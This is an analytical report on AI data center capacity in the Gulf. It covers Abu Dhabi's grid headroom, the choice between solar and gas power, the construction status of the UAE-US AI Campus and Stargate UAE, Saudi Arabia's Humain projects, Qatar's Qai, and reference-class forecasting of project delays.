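Gas turbines also produce less electricity in hot weather, because hot air is thinner and they take in less of it. At 40°C the loss is around 15% of the standard rating, unless the plant cools its intake air or the owner has already allowed for the heat in the stated capacity.

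### An August night

Demand on the grid is hardest to meet on August evenings, when air conditioners are still running but solar panels produce nothing. Abu Dhabi has 25 GW of installed capacity, according to the emirate's energy regulator in The National's *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (2026). Probably about 4 GW of that is solar, since the whole country had 6.8 GW of renewables at the end of 2024 (Rahman, 2025, *UAE’s clean energy capacity to exceed 22GW by 2031*) and Dubai owned just over 3 GW of them.

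The table below is a rough estimate. It applies EWEC's expected demand growth of 5% a year to the 2022 peak. It also assumes that evening demand is 90% of the peak and that a tenth of the plants are out of service or in reserve. The 2030 column adds the four new plants listed earlier and assumes none of the old ones close. Neither column includes new demand from the campus.

| | August 2026 | August 2030 |
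|---|---|---|
| Capacity available after sunset | 21.0 GW | 28.9 GW |
| Out of service or in reserve | 2.1 GW | 2.9 GW |
| Evening demand | 17.9 GW | 21.8 GW |
| Left for a campus | 1.0 GW | 4.2 GW |

On these numbers, Abu Dhabi could connect roughly the first gigawatt of the campus with the plants it has now, but by 2030 it couldn't supply the 5.9 to 7 GW that the full campus needs. EWEC's 2024 plan called for 9.3 GW of gas capacity by 2030, including 4.2 GW from extending or rebuilding old plants. If those plants closed instead, less than half a gigawatt of spare capacity would be left.

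The estimate could be off by a couple of gigawatts in either direction. The war has reduced demand for now, with Dubai's power generation down 6.6% in the second quarter of 2026, MEES reports. Dubai can supply a little extra power, since it has 13.9 GW of gas and steam capacity and a peak demand of 11.4 GW, according to DEWA's *Annual Statistics Booklet 2025*. A stronger link to the other Gulf grids, due in early 2027, will be able to carry about 3.5 GW to the UAE, but the neighboring countries also need power for cooling on hot nights.

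The campus could also use less power on the worst evenings. If it stopped for four hours on 60 evenings, it would lose 240 hours, or 2.7% of the year. A three-month training run over the summer would lose about 11% of its time, which a developer might accept in exchange for an earlier connection.

Saudi Arabia has a similar system and a much larger grid. The Saudi Power Procurement Company is the single buyer, and Saudi Energy, formerly the Saudi Electricity Company, runs the grid. Saudi Energy sold 349 TWh in 2025, and demand on its grid peaked at 77 GW, according to MEES. A campus that draws 5.9 GW would add less than 8% to that peak, compared with about 30% in Abu Dhabi. The Saudi Power Procurement Company recently signed for a 2.3 GW gas plant and launched a tender for 12 GWh of batteries in April. But ordinary growth in demand uses up much of this new capacity. The peak rose by about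 2 GW in 2025 alone, so despite its size, the grid doesn't necessarily have power to spare in summer.

### Five gigawatts from the sun

Masdar's plant has 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock, or 24 GWh a day. If the panels average 23% of their rated output over a full day, they produce about 29 GWh, which leaves some for battery losses. The customer can use the solar power directly for perhaps ten hours, so the batteries have to supply the other 14 GWh. Their 19 GWh capacity leaves some margin for aging and late sunrises.

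That margin is too small if dust halves a day's output. The panels would then produce about 14 GWh, leaving the plant 10 GWh short. Batteries of this size can store power from noon to midnight, but not from spring to August, so the grid's gas plants have to fill the gap.

A campus with 5 GW of IT load and a PUE of 1.18 would need six such plants, with a total of 31 GW of panels and 114 GWh of batteries, costing $36.6 billion. At a peak PUE of 1.4, it would need seven, costing $42.7 billion. Building and equipping the campus would cost $190 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, so six solar plants would add about a fifth. A rich government could afford that, but the scale is a bigger obstacle because the six plants would have about twice the solar capacity that EWEC forecasts for all of Abu Dhabi in 2030.

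### Gas, and what it is worth

Gas plants would cost far less to build. Most of the UAE's gas comes from Abu Dhabi's own fields. The Dolphin pipeline has brought more from Qatar since 2007, and normally carries about 2 billion cubic feet a day. A campus drawing 5.9 GW from combined-cycle plants with 60% efficiency would need about 800 million cubic feet a day, or 40% of the pipeline's normal flow. Open-cycle plants with 40% efficiency would need 1.2 billion.

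Gulf governments have long sold gas to their own power plants for less than it would earn abroad. Abu Dhabi exports liquefied natural gas, so gas that a campus burns has a cost even if EWEC pays little for it. Suppose the domestic price is $2 per million British thermal units and the same gas would earn $8 as an export, after liquefaction and shipping. The campus would then use gas worth about $2.4 billion a year while EWEC paid $0.6 billion, leaving the state with a hidden cost of about $1.8 billion. (Gas that can't leave through the Strait of Hormuz is worth much less while restrictions on shipping last.)

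The choice between solar and gas depends on which of these gas prices the government uses. A plant like Taweelah C running at full load makes electricity for about 1.9 cents per kilowatt-hour at the domestic gas price of $2, and 5.3 cents at the export price of $8. Round-the-clock solar power from Masdar's plant costs 5.6 cents, which is about three times the cost of gas power at the domestic price but about the same as at the export price. These estimates spread capital costs over 30 years at 7% interest and leave out maintenance. The low solar prices the Gulf is known for, such as 1.3 cents at one Abu Dhabi solar farm, are for daytime power only.

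A data center may not get the subsidized price. Abu Dhabi's government sets what customers pay (Hundt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026, *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*). It now plans a tariff for data centers that covers the real cost of their supply and any grid upgrades, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi To Launch Dedicated Power Tariff For AI Data Centre Expansion*. An official at the energy department promised prices "comparable to anywhere else in the world", which suggests that Abu Dhabi doesn't intend to offer the world's lowest prices.

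Electricity prices will probably not determine where companies train models. A campus with 1 GW of IT load pays about $100 million more a year for each extra cent per kilowatt-hour. Its servers and networks cost $26 billion, so if they last five years, a one-week delay also costs about $100 million.

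## The Abu Dhabi campus: what is announced, under construction and running

Only 200 MW of the 5 GW announced for the Abu Dhabi campus is clearly under construction, in two buildings of 100 MW each. The companies promised to have them ready in 2026, but by early December no one had publicly confirmed that either was running. News reports often overstate the project's size or progress, partly because they confuse the campus with Stargate UAE, the first project on its site.

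### The campus and Stargate UAE

Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the full campus would have 5 GW of data centers on 10 square miles (26 square kilometers). The Emirati AI company G42 would build it and operate it with several American companies.

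Stargate UAE is a 1 GW complex inside that campus. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published a week after Trump's visit, lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. The complex is named after Stargate, the venture OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank use to build data centers in the United States.

Reports often confuse the size of Stargate UAE with that of the whole Abu Dhabi campus. Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, from January 2026, gives the campus's 5 GW as the capacity of Stargate UAE. It also gives the site's area as 19.2 square kilometers instead of 26. The difference in area hardly matters, since even the smaller site would have almost 0.4 square kilometers for each of fifty 100 MW buildings.

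Sources also use "first phase" to mean different amounts of capacity. In the Commerce Department's announcement it means the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE, while later reports often use it for the first 200 MW. In June, Zawya (2026) cited unnamed officials who said a 500 MW first phase would come online before the end of the year.

The 500 MW figure is almost certainly wrong. G42, OpenAI and the building contractor all give 200 MW. Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds the campus, had almost 370 MW under construction or in final testing across the UAE in August, according to its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). It could hardly open 500 MW at one site four months later.

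The partners didn't specify in their launch announcements whether the gigawatt is IT load or site power. Epoch AI treats it as IT load, in which case the site would draw about 1.25 GW at a PUE of 1.25. If the gigawatt also covers cooling, about 800 MW is left for computing.

### Eighteen months of construction

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which tracks the site by satellite, dates the first land clearing to June 9, 2025, less than a month after the unveiling. By November 16, both buildings were partly constructed, and there was no clear sign of a third.

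G42 said in October 2025 that the first 200 MW was on schedule for 2026. It expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* covered the same progress report and described the full timeline as still unconfirmed.

On February 12, 2026, the contractor ALEC Holdings told investors that the structures were standing and that mechanical, electrical and plumbing work was well under way, Zawya reported. This work is a large part of the job because the halls need transformers, backup power, pumps and cooling equipment before any chips can run.

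The war with Iran began that same month. Jasmin said it caused no "hiccups" in delivery, because Khazna had bought its equipment early and had hundreds of pieces in storage on site. By around May, about 12 months after the announcement, Khazna had enclosed both buildings and placed equipment on their roofs, and crews were installing more inside.

The contractor, ALEC Holdings, reviewed how the war would affect costs and delivery on each of its projects, charged the full effect to its second-quarter results and reported a loss (ALEC Holdings, 2026). Since the company also builds hotels and much else, the loss doesn't show that Stargate UAE is late. ALEC's building revenue more than doubled to 5.8 billion dirhams ($1.6 billion) in the first half of the year, and Gulf Construction (2026) lists Stargate first among the projects behind the increase.

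On May 9 the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that a first batch of advanced AI chips was already in the country (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). They may not all be for Stargate UAE, because other companies import AI chips for their own data centers in the UAE.

### No confirmation that it is running

The first phase could still open in 2026, as originally promised, but it has probably missed its third-quarter target. In December 2025, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala expected the phase to be complete in the third quarter of 2026, Cabral reported, but that quarter ended without an announced opening. In May, Al Otaiba expected the first 200 MW "very soon", and in August, Khazna still planned to hand over capacity to customers this year.

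More recent statements don't settle whether the first phase is running. In late October, the adviser Andrea Zanon wrote in The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) that it was unclear how far the phase had progressed. On November 4, Rod Solaimani, who leads OpenAI's policy work in the region, talked to the state news agency, WAM, about computing capacity and the company's partnership with the UAE. WAM's report (2026) contains no mention of capacity in operation, which he would have had good reason to bring up if the buildings had been running.

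Epoch AI is the main independent check, but the newest satellite image it uses was a year old when it updated its estimate on November 23. That update put current capacity at 0 MW and projected that both buildings would be operational on December 1. To estimate progress since the image, Epoch AI compared the site with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate. In November 2025, the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were moving faster. The Ajman building is more than a year late and now due in December 2026, so Epoch AI expects all three to be ready that month. If its database now counts the 200 MW as running, that is still a forecast.

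After a handover from Khazna, crews would still have to install the racks and get them working as one cluster before OpenAI could start training.

If the buildings open in December, construction will have taken about 18 months from the first land clearing. Jasmin said he had never seen a project of this scale move so quickly in nearly 30 years in the industry, but the largest American sites also go from empty land to operation in under two years. Because construction in the Gulf isn't much faster, any speed advantage would have to come from avoiding the years that developers elsewhere spend waiting for power.

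### What 200 MW could train

With 200 MW of IT load, the two buildings could run roughly 84,000 to 96,000 GB300 chips, depending on how much power goes to equipment outside the racks. Epoch AI puts their computing capacity at 253,000 H100 equivalents. A large training run uses about 100,000 chips, so a developer could train a large model in Abu Dhabi if it had both buildings to itself. The run would not set a size record, because New Carlisle in Indiana has five times as much power.

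Epoch AI estimates that the full gigawatt would provide computing capacity equivalent to about 2 million H100s. That is eight times the capacity of the first two buildings for five times the power, because Epoch AI expects the later buildings to use newer chips.

Whether all of Stargate UAE could work on one training run depends on the network. OpenAI calls it a 1 GW cluster, but Khazna expects its individual AI clusters to reach up to 250 MW. If that limit applies here, Stargate UAE would have at least four clusters, and a single run across all of them would need very fast links between buildings. The distances are manageable, since a square site of 26 square kilometers would be about 5 km on each side.

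The partners have mostly described uses other than training. The Commerce Department expected American cloud companies to offer fast services to nearly half the world's population, who live within 2,000 miles of the UAE. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished one-gigawatt facility would be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced AI models. Both statements describe inference. OpenAI could still train models there, but its launch announcement doesn't commit it to doing so.

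### Who owns, operates and rents it

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42's subsidiary Khazna is the campus's landlord. It builds data centers, leases them to customers and runs the buildings with its own staff. Under the partners' plan, OpenAI and Oracle operate the computing equipment inside.

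G42 probably also owns the chips, according to Epoch AI, which lists OpenAI as their user. Reported export agreements suggest that Oracle may be able to buy some too. If G42 does own the chips, it is paying for most of the project, because servers and networks make up about two thirds of the cost of a finished site. OpenAI would then rent the capacity, which makes it easier to expand abroad because it doesn't have to raise the money for chips first.

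OpenAI's share of the gigawatt isn't public. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the only user, which may mean it gets the full gigawatt, but the Commerce Department announced that computing on the campus was reserved for American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. Oracle, a cloud company, could rent part of its capacity to other customers. Serving every institution in the country, as Ellison promised, would also take up some of the chips, whoever leases them.

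As part of the deal, the UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region are discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If Abu Dhabi's funds join, the emirate could be OpenAI's landlord, the owner of its chips and one of its investors. That would give it some influence if it wanted OpenAI to train a frontier model in Abu Dhabi.

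### What the $30 billion covers

The UAE's minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said in January that the campus would cost more than $30 billion, but Reuters gives $30 billion as the cost of the 1 GW Stargate UAE alone. OpenAI and G42 didn't disclose a cost at the launch, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*.

Reuters' version fits the size of the project much better. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE's one gigawatt will cost $37.9 billion including chips, with $7.6 billion of that for the first 200 MW. The land, buildings and utility works for the whole campus would alone cost around $60 billion, twice the minister's figure. He was probably talking about Stargate UAE, which people often confuse with the campus.

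The estimate had already risen by January. Cabral reports that the initial forecast, in spring 2025, was in the $20 billion range, about a third less than the minister's figure. Protection against air attack will increase the cost further.

### Microsoft and the other tenants

Microsoft is the largest known American investor in UAE data centers besides the Stargate partners. According to Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), it plans to spend more than $7.9 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure there from 2026 through 2029, which would bring its total since 2023 to $15.2 billion. If Microsoft spent all of the $7.9 billion on new data centers, it would pay for about 200 MW, including the chips, at Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt.

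Microsoft and G42 announced an expansion in November 2025 in which Khazna would supply another 200 MW, with the first of it due before the end of 2026. The first part of Stargate UAE has the same capacity and target date, so the two projects are easy to confuse. Microsoft also has a stake in G42, which it bought for $1.5 billion in 2024.

Amazon and Google also run cloud data centers in the UAE. Khazna has around 300 MW in operation across the country, and Jasmin said customers had already leased the roughly 370 MW Khazna was adding. Most of this capacity is in small data centers at different sites, which suits cloud customers and inference but adds little to the size of the largest training run possible there.

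The campus is also a new kind of site for its operator, Khazna. Jasmin said running 100 MW is very different from running 20 or 30 MW, and the company has expanded its operations team from 20 people to more than 230 in under a year to prepare.

### After the first two buildings

The remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE has named partners and an agreement behind it, but there is no public evidence that construction has started. Epoch AI saw no expansion in its latest image. Khazna's figures from August suggest that little changed in the following nine months. Of the 370 MW it was building across the UAE, the first two buildings account for 200 MW. The other 170 MW has to cover everything else Khazna had under way, so there was room for one more 100 MW building on the campus at most. (This assumes that Jasmin counted the campus in his total. He was describing all of Khazna's capacity in the UAE,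 so he probably did.)

This makes Epoch AI's forecast for the full gigawatt look too early. Its median date, January 2028, allows for staggered starts. In its optimistic case, eight more buildings start together in December 2025, take a year and a half like the first two, and are ready by the third quarter of 2027. But if all eight had been under way by August 2026, Khazna's total would have been around 1,000 MW. If they start now, on the same assumptions they would be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest, and more likely toward the end of that year, which matches G42's estimate of three years from October 2025.

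US limits on chip exports could delay the campus further. The reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both buy about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. That many chips in VR200 racks would need about 313 MW for the racks alone, so filling the other 800 MW would take around two and a half years unless Washington allows more.

The other 4 GW has a designated site but is still only planned. In October 2025, G42 executive Talal Al Kaissi said the company was in "deep discussions" about it with other large American cloud companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. The same month, Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) named Google, Microsoft and the chip designer AMD among the companies in advanced talks with G42. A year later, The National still described everything beyond the first gigawatt as only on paper.

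| Part of the plan | Capacity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First two buildings of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | under construction, due in 2026, no confirmation that they are running |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 MW | agreed between the partners, no public evidence of construction |
| Rest of the campus | 4,000 MW | announced, no confirmed tenants |

The remaining 4 GW may not be built on this site. Since the Iranian attacks, officials have been considering dispersing it across several sites in the UAE, and four of Reuters' sources think this is likely. G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was going as planned but that the details were under continuous review. If the 4 GW is dispersed, the largest single site in Abu Dhabi would be the 1 GW Stargate UAE, with less than half the capacity Microsoft plans for Fairwater by spring 2028.

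## Saudi Arabia's and Qatar's projects

Saudi Arabia plans at least as much AI capacity as the UAE, but work on its first gigawatt-scale campus began more than a year later, and only 100 MW of that campus is under construction. Most of the plans belong to Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), set up in May 2025. Humain aims to have 3 GW of data centers by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034.

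### What runs today

Saudi Arabia's data centers had a combined capacity of 467 MW in early 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to Okaz's *السعودية تحقق المركز الثاني عالمياً في جاذبية أسواق مراكز البيانات*. There are more than 60 of them, so they average less than 8 MW each. The communications minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, said the kingdom has 47% of data center capacity in the Middle East and North Africa, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test*. That implies about 1 GW for the whole region, roughly what Amazon has at New Carlisle alone.

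Humain's share of the 467 MW isn't public. Capacity (2025) reported that in August 2025 Humain was building data centers in Riyadh and Dammam and expected to open them in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW. By September 2026 it had a cloud service running on Nvidia B300 chips and another system on AMD chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. So Humain has working data centers, but it didn't say how much power these systems use when it announced them.

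Humain has raised its 2030 target to 3 GW. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, originally planned 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034, EnterpriseAM reported in 2025. The government's strategy from that year aimed for only about 1.5 GW nationwide by 2030, according to National Law Review's *Saudi Arabia's Data Centre Expansion* (2026). Al-Swaha now gives 3 GW by 2030 as the figure for the whole kingdom, which would leave no room for other companies' data centers if Humain met its target.

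### Oxagon

Humain's best-documented site is at Oxagon, the industrial city of Neom, a huge Red Sea coast development that the government has scaled back. The Riyadh developer DataVolt will own and operate the campus. According to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026), DataVolt belongs to the group that incubated the Saudi power company Acwa, and DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, expects the kingdom to become one of the largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years.

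At the end of August 2026, Humain and DataVolt announced that they had started building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus, whose first phase totals 360 MW. The companies expect the 100 MW to be available in 2028, although part of it may open in the last quarter of 2027.

Neom and DataVolt originally agreed, in February 2025, on a 1.5 GW first phase that would operate by 2028, with an investment of about $5 billion, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The whole campus is now planned at 1.5 GW, and only a fifteenth of that has a completion date. The original budget was also too small for 1.5 GW. At Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt, excluding chips, $5 billion pays for about 400 MW, which is close to the current first phase.

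If DataVolt does finish all 1.5 GW, Oxagon will be about as large as xAI plans to make Colossus 2 in 2027.

### Riyadh

Humain invited bids in October for a 100 MW data center called Al-Saad in Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the construction contract at $1 billion and mentions an option to expand to 200 MW. If Humain picks a contractor in early 2027 and construction takes 18 months, as it did in Abu Dhabi, Al-Saad will open in the second half of 2028.

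Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology company, has a larger contract, already in execution, to build 250 MW for Humain for 8.8 billion riyals ($2.3 billion), according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). Humain is also building an AI data center in Riyadh with Center3, a subsidiary of the telecom company STC. The contract for its first phase is worth an estimated $200 million, enough for about 20 MW at Al-Saad's price per megawatt.

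Humain has 211 plots of land with access to about 14 GW of power and has issued tenders for a 6 GW campus east of Riyadh, which would be larger than the entire Abu Dhabi campus (Diaaeddine, 2026, *Saudi Arabia's data center race*). But land and a tender are very early steps, and Humain would have to build thirteen times the country's current capacity on one site.

### The xAI facility

Humain's project for Elon Musk's xAI is the one most clearly connected to frontier training among its planned projects, because xAI trains frontier models itself. The two companies agreed in November 2025 to build 500 MW of data centers in Saudi Arabia. Humain then invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX acquired it, according to ServerNews' *Humain из Саудовской Аравии инвестировала $3 млрд в стартап xAI Илона Маска*. A year after the agreement, there is no public evidence that construction has started.

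Humain's investment became a stake of about 0.24% in SpaceX, too small to give it much say over where xAI trains its models. If the 500 MW is IT load, the finished facility would have just over half the capacity that Colossus 2 had in September 2026. xAI would have little reason to move its largest training run to Saudi Arabia unless it needed both sites or couldn't expand at home.

### Contracts in megawatts

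The cloud company Nebius, based in the Netherlands, is the first customer at Oxagon. It signed a preliminary agreement in October to take up to 50 MW, half the capacity under construction, Arab News reported. Nebius would bring its own Nvidia systems and rent them to its customers around the world. At 225 kW per rack, 50 MW could run about 16,000 VR200-generation chips. The agreement only outlines the commercial terms, so Nebius can still withdraw.

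The same month, Humain and Nvidia announced up to 84 MW of new systems with about 27,000 chips. The first 14 MW has about 6,000 B300 chips, and installation was due to start by the end of 2026. The other 70 MW would follow from mid-2027 with about 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips. Of this, 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer, and the companies still have to sign final agreements, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

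The 70 MW is probably IT load, since 21,000 chips in VR200 racks would draw about 66 MW. Even if all 27,000 chips worked on one training run, the cluster would have about a quarter as many chips as a large US one. Humain and Nvidia originally spoke of up to 500 MW over five years.

Humain has two other large agreements for computing. Its joint venture with AMD and the network company Cisco is to start with a 100 MW data center. Amin told Reuters that Luma AI, a startup that makes video models, had contracted for all of that capacity (*AMD, Cisco, and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture*). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, plans to install up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh. If they were all GB300s, they would need about 310 MW, though Amazon also designs its own chips, which use less power.

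| Partner | Capacity | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 500 MW | data centers | announced, binding terms not public |
| AWS | up to about 310 MW | AI chips in Riyadh | announced partnership, binding terms not public |
| Al Moammar | 250 MW | construction | binding contract |
| Luma AI | 100 MW | computing from the AMD and Cisco venture | contracted, according to Amin |
| Nvidia, first part | 14 MW | chips for Humain's cloud | installation due to start in late 2026 |
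| Nvidia, second part | 70 MW | chips, mostly for a US customer | subject to final agreements |
| Nebius | up to 50 MW | space at Oxagon | preliminary |

These capacities can't simply be added up, because Al Moammar may be constructing halls for one of the other partners.

### The 1.7 GW target for 2027

In October, Amin said Humain was targeting 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027. If he meant data centers in operation, Humain would have to build more than three times the country's existing capacity in little over a year. That is almost certainly impossible, because Oxagon will have at most 100 MW by then, Al-Saad doesn't have a contractor, and the 250 MW from Al Moammar would have to be built very quickly.

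Chip deployments are even further behind. The only ones with public dates in 2027 or earlier are the 84 MW from Nvidia and the first part of Nebius's 50 MW, which together are less than 8% of the target. Filling 1.7 GW would take about 800,000 GB300s, and Saudi Arabia, unlike the UAE, isn't exempt from US license requirements.

Amin may have been counting projects at all stages. The xAI facility, the AWS chips, the Al Moammar contract, the first phase of Oxagon, an expanded Al-Saad and the Luma AI project total about 1.7 GW if none of them overlap. The match with Amin's figure could be a coincidence, but the figure makes more sense as a total of planned capacity than as a forecast of how much will operate.

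### How Humain pays for it

Amin originally estimated that 6.6 GW would cost $77 billion. That is $11.7 billion per gigawatt, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure without chips, so he probably excluded chips. At Epoch AI's full cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, Humain's 3 GW target for 2030 would cost $114 billion.

The state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain on November 1, 2026, a year after signing a non-binding term sheet. It is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and digital assets, and PIF keeps the other 51%, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. Aramco also plans to use Humain's services in its own operations.

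With borrowing, that cash can fund larger projects. The consultants Alvarez & Marsal expect lenders to provide about three quarters of the money for Saudi data centers through 2030, according to *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). With that share of debt, Aramco's $2.6 billion would support projects worth around $11 billion, enough for about 900 MW of data center halls without chips, or 290 MW with them.

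PIF has told its companies to rely less on state money, so Humain is looking for outside investors. It plans to list its shares by 2029 and to raise an initial $2.5 billion for a domestic data-center fund, with a separate fund for chips. It wants to sign customers first and then borrow against their contracts, but a bank can't rely on a preliminary agreement like the one with Nebius.

Aramco's investment doesn't show that private investors will follow. Jesse Marks, who runs Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that the deal could mean Saudi Arabia is lining up its energy, finance and technology institutions behind one industry. A more cautious reading, he said, is that Humain is struggling to attract private money and the deal just moves risk from one state-controlled institution to another. One private investor that has shown interest is AirTrunk, a data-center company owned mainly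 by Blackstone. It announced a partnership with Humain in 2025 with an initial investment of about $3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025).

### Paying for the grid before the chips

In November, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. The agreements turn part of a non-binding January framework, worth up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW, into loans. One loan, of up to $293 million, is for chips that use about 25 MW. The other, of up to $373 million, is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could serve up to 1 GW of IT load, Arab News reported.

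Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) interprets this as a bet that grid connections will become a bigger bottleneck than chips. That is plausible, but the costs of the grid and the chips also matter. The grid loan is about 1% of the cost of building and equipping a gigawatt of capacity. Servers and networks for 25 MW would cost around $650 million at Epoch AI's prices, so the chip loan pays for less than half of them.

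Humain can therefore prepare for a gigawatt without committing to one. Starting with the grid and buying chips once a customer has signed makes sense, because grid equipment takes a long time to build and keeps its value for decades, while chips soon become outdated and need a US license. The loan is weak evidence that Humain will fill the gigawatt. The connections also may not all serve one campus, since they are for Humain's data centers across the country.

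Later on, the work could still save years. Al-Swaha claims that the kingdom has 12.8 GW of power available for data centers, but developers can use it only where there are lines and substations. Sayed A., an executive at Graystone Capital, told Arab News that the main constraint was high-voltage equipment and connection times at particular sites. He also estimated that data centers could require another 2.5 to 5 GW of firm generation through 2030, which the loan doesn't cover.

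Siemens Energy head Christian Bruch believes Saudi Arabia can supply AI data centers faster than the United States because it coordinates the expansion of its power system. He has a commercial interest in the kingdom, since his company is discussing more gas-fired plants there. The company's turbine sales pipeline extends through 2032, so to deliver quickly it would have to reserve factory capacity for Saudi Arabia.

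### Qatar's program

Qatar's AI company, Qai, belongs to the country's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority. In December 2025, Qai formed a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investment company Brookfield to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and selected other countries. The partners did not announce how much capacity they would build in Qatar. By Epoch AI's cost estimates, the full $20 billion would pay for about 500 MW of data center capacity, including chips.

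In Qatar, Qai is installing AI chips with the local data-center operator MEEZA, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). The venture's largest known project is at the Drax power station in northern England. Qai and Brookfield agreed in November to invest £2.5 billion ($3.4 billion) there, and the site's capacity could eventually exceed 1 GW, according to MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026).

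EnterpriseAM's *QIA and Brookfield back a GBP 2.5 bn data center* (2026) explains that the first phase at Drax would use up to 100 MW from early 2028 through the power station's existing grid connection, avoiding a British queue that can last into the 2030s. Qatar's AI company is paying for a faster connection abroad even though Qatar has some of the world's largest gas reserves.

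## How Gulf megaprojects have kept to their schedules

G42, Humain and EWEC each set the completion dates for their own projects. Earlier projects in the region provide one check on those dates. They range from solar farms that opened on time to a city for nine million people that Saudi Arabia has stopped building.

### Forecasting from finished projects

Planners usually estimate a completion date by listing the tasks and adding up how long each should take. This leaves out the problems nobody has thought of. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed looking at how long similar projects took instead. Reference-class forecasting turns that idea into a procedure with three steps:

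1. Collect finished projects that resemble the new one. They are the reference class.
2. Divide each project's actual duration by its planned duration, counting from the same starting point. The result is its slip ratio.
3. Multiply the new project's planned duration by the ratios from the reference class.

Suppose five finished power plants have slip ratios (actual build time divided by planned build time) of 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.2, and a developer plans to build a sixth in three years. The middle ratio of 1.4 gives a forecast of 4.2 years. A cautious customer might use 1.6, which four of the five plants stayed within, and expect 4.8 years. The forecaster can adjust the forecast if the new project is unusual, but only on hard evidence, because otherwise it becomes too optimistic again.

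The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg had developed the practical version with the consultancy Cowi, and he has collected data on large projects ever since. The latest results are in Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, which compares final costs with budgets for 11,011 projects of 23 types. These are some of them:

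| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share that overran by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the pattern to modularity. A solar farm is one small unit repeated many thousands of times, so the crew gets better with practice and a fault in one panel doesn't affect the rest. Most nuclear plants are closer to one-off designs, with parts that depend on each other.

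Modular projects also have less extreme overruns than other projects. Each time the multiple of the budget doubles, the share of over-budget projects that reach it falls by a factor of about six for modular projects, but only by half for all others. For those other projects, the average of past results is a poor guide, because extreme overruns are common enough to distort it and a single one can outweigh dozens of ordinary results.

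The researchers had no independent measure of modularity. They classified the four project types with the lowest average overruns as modular, then found that modular projects had lower overruns. This weakens the case that modularity explains the lower overruns, but it doesn't affect the ranking in the table.

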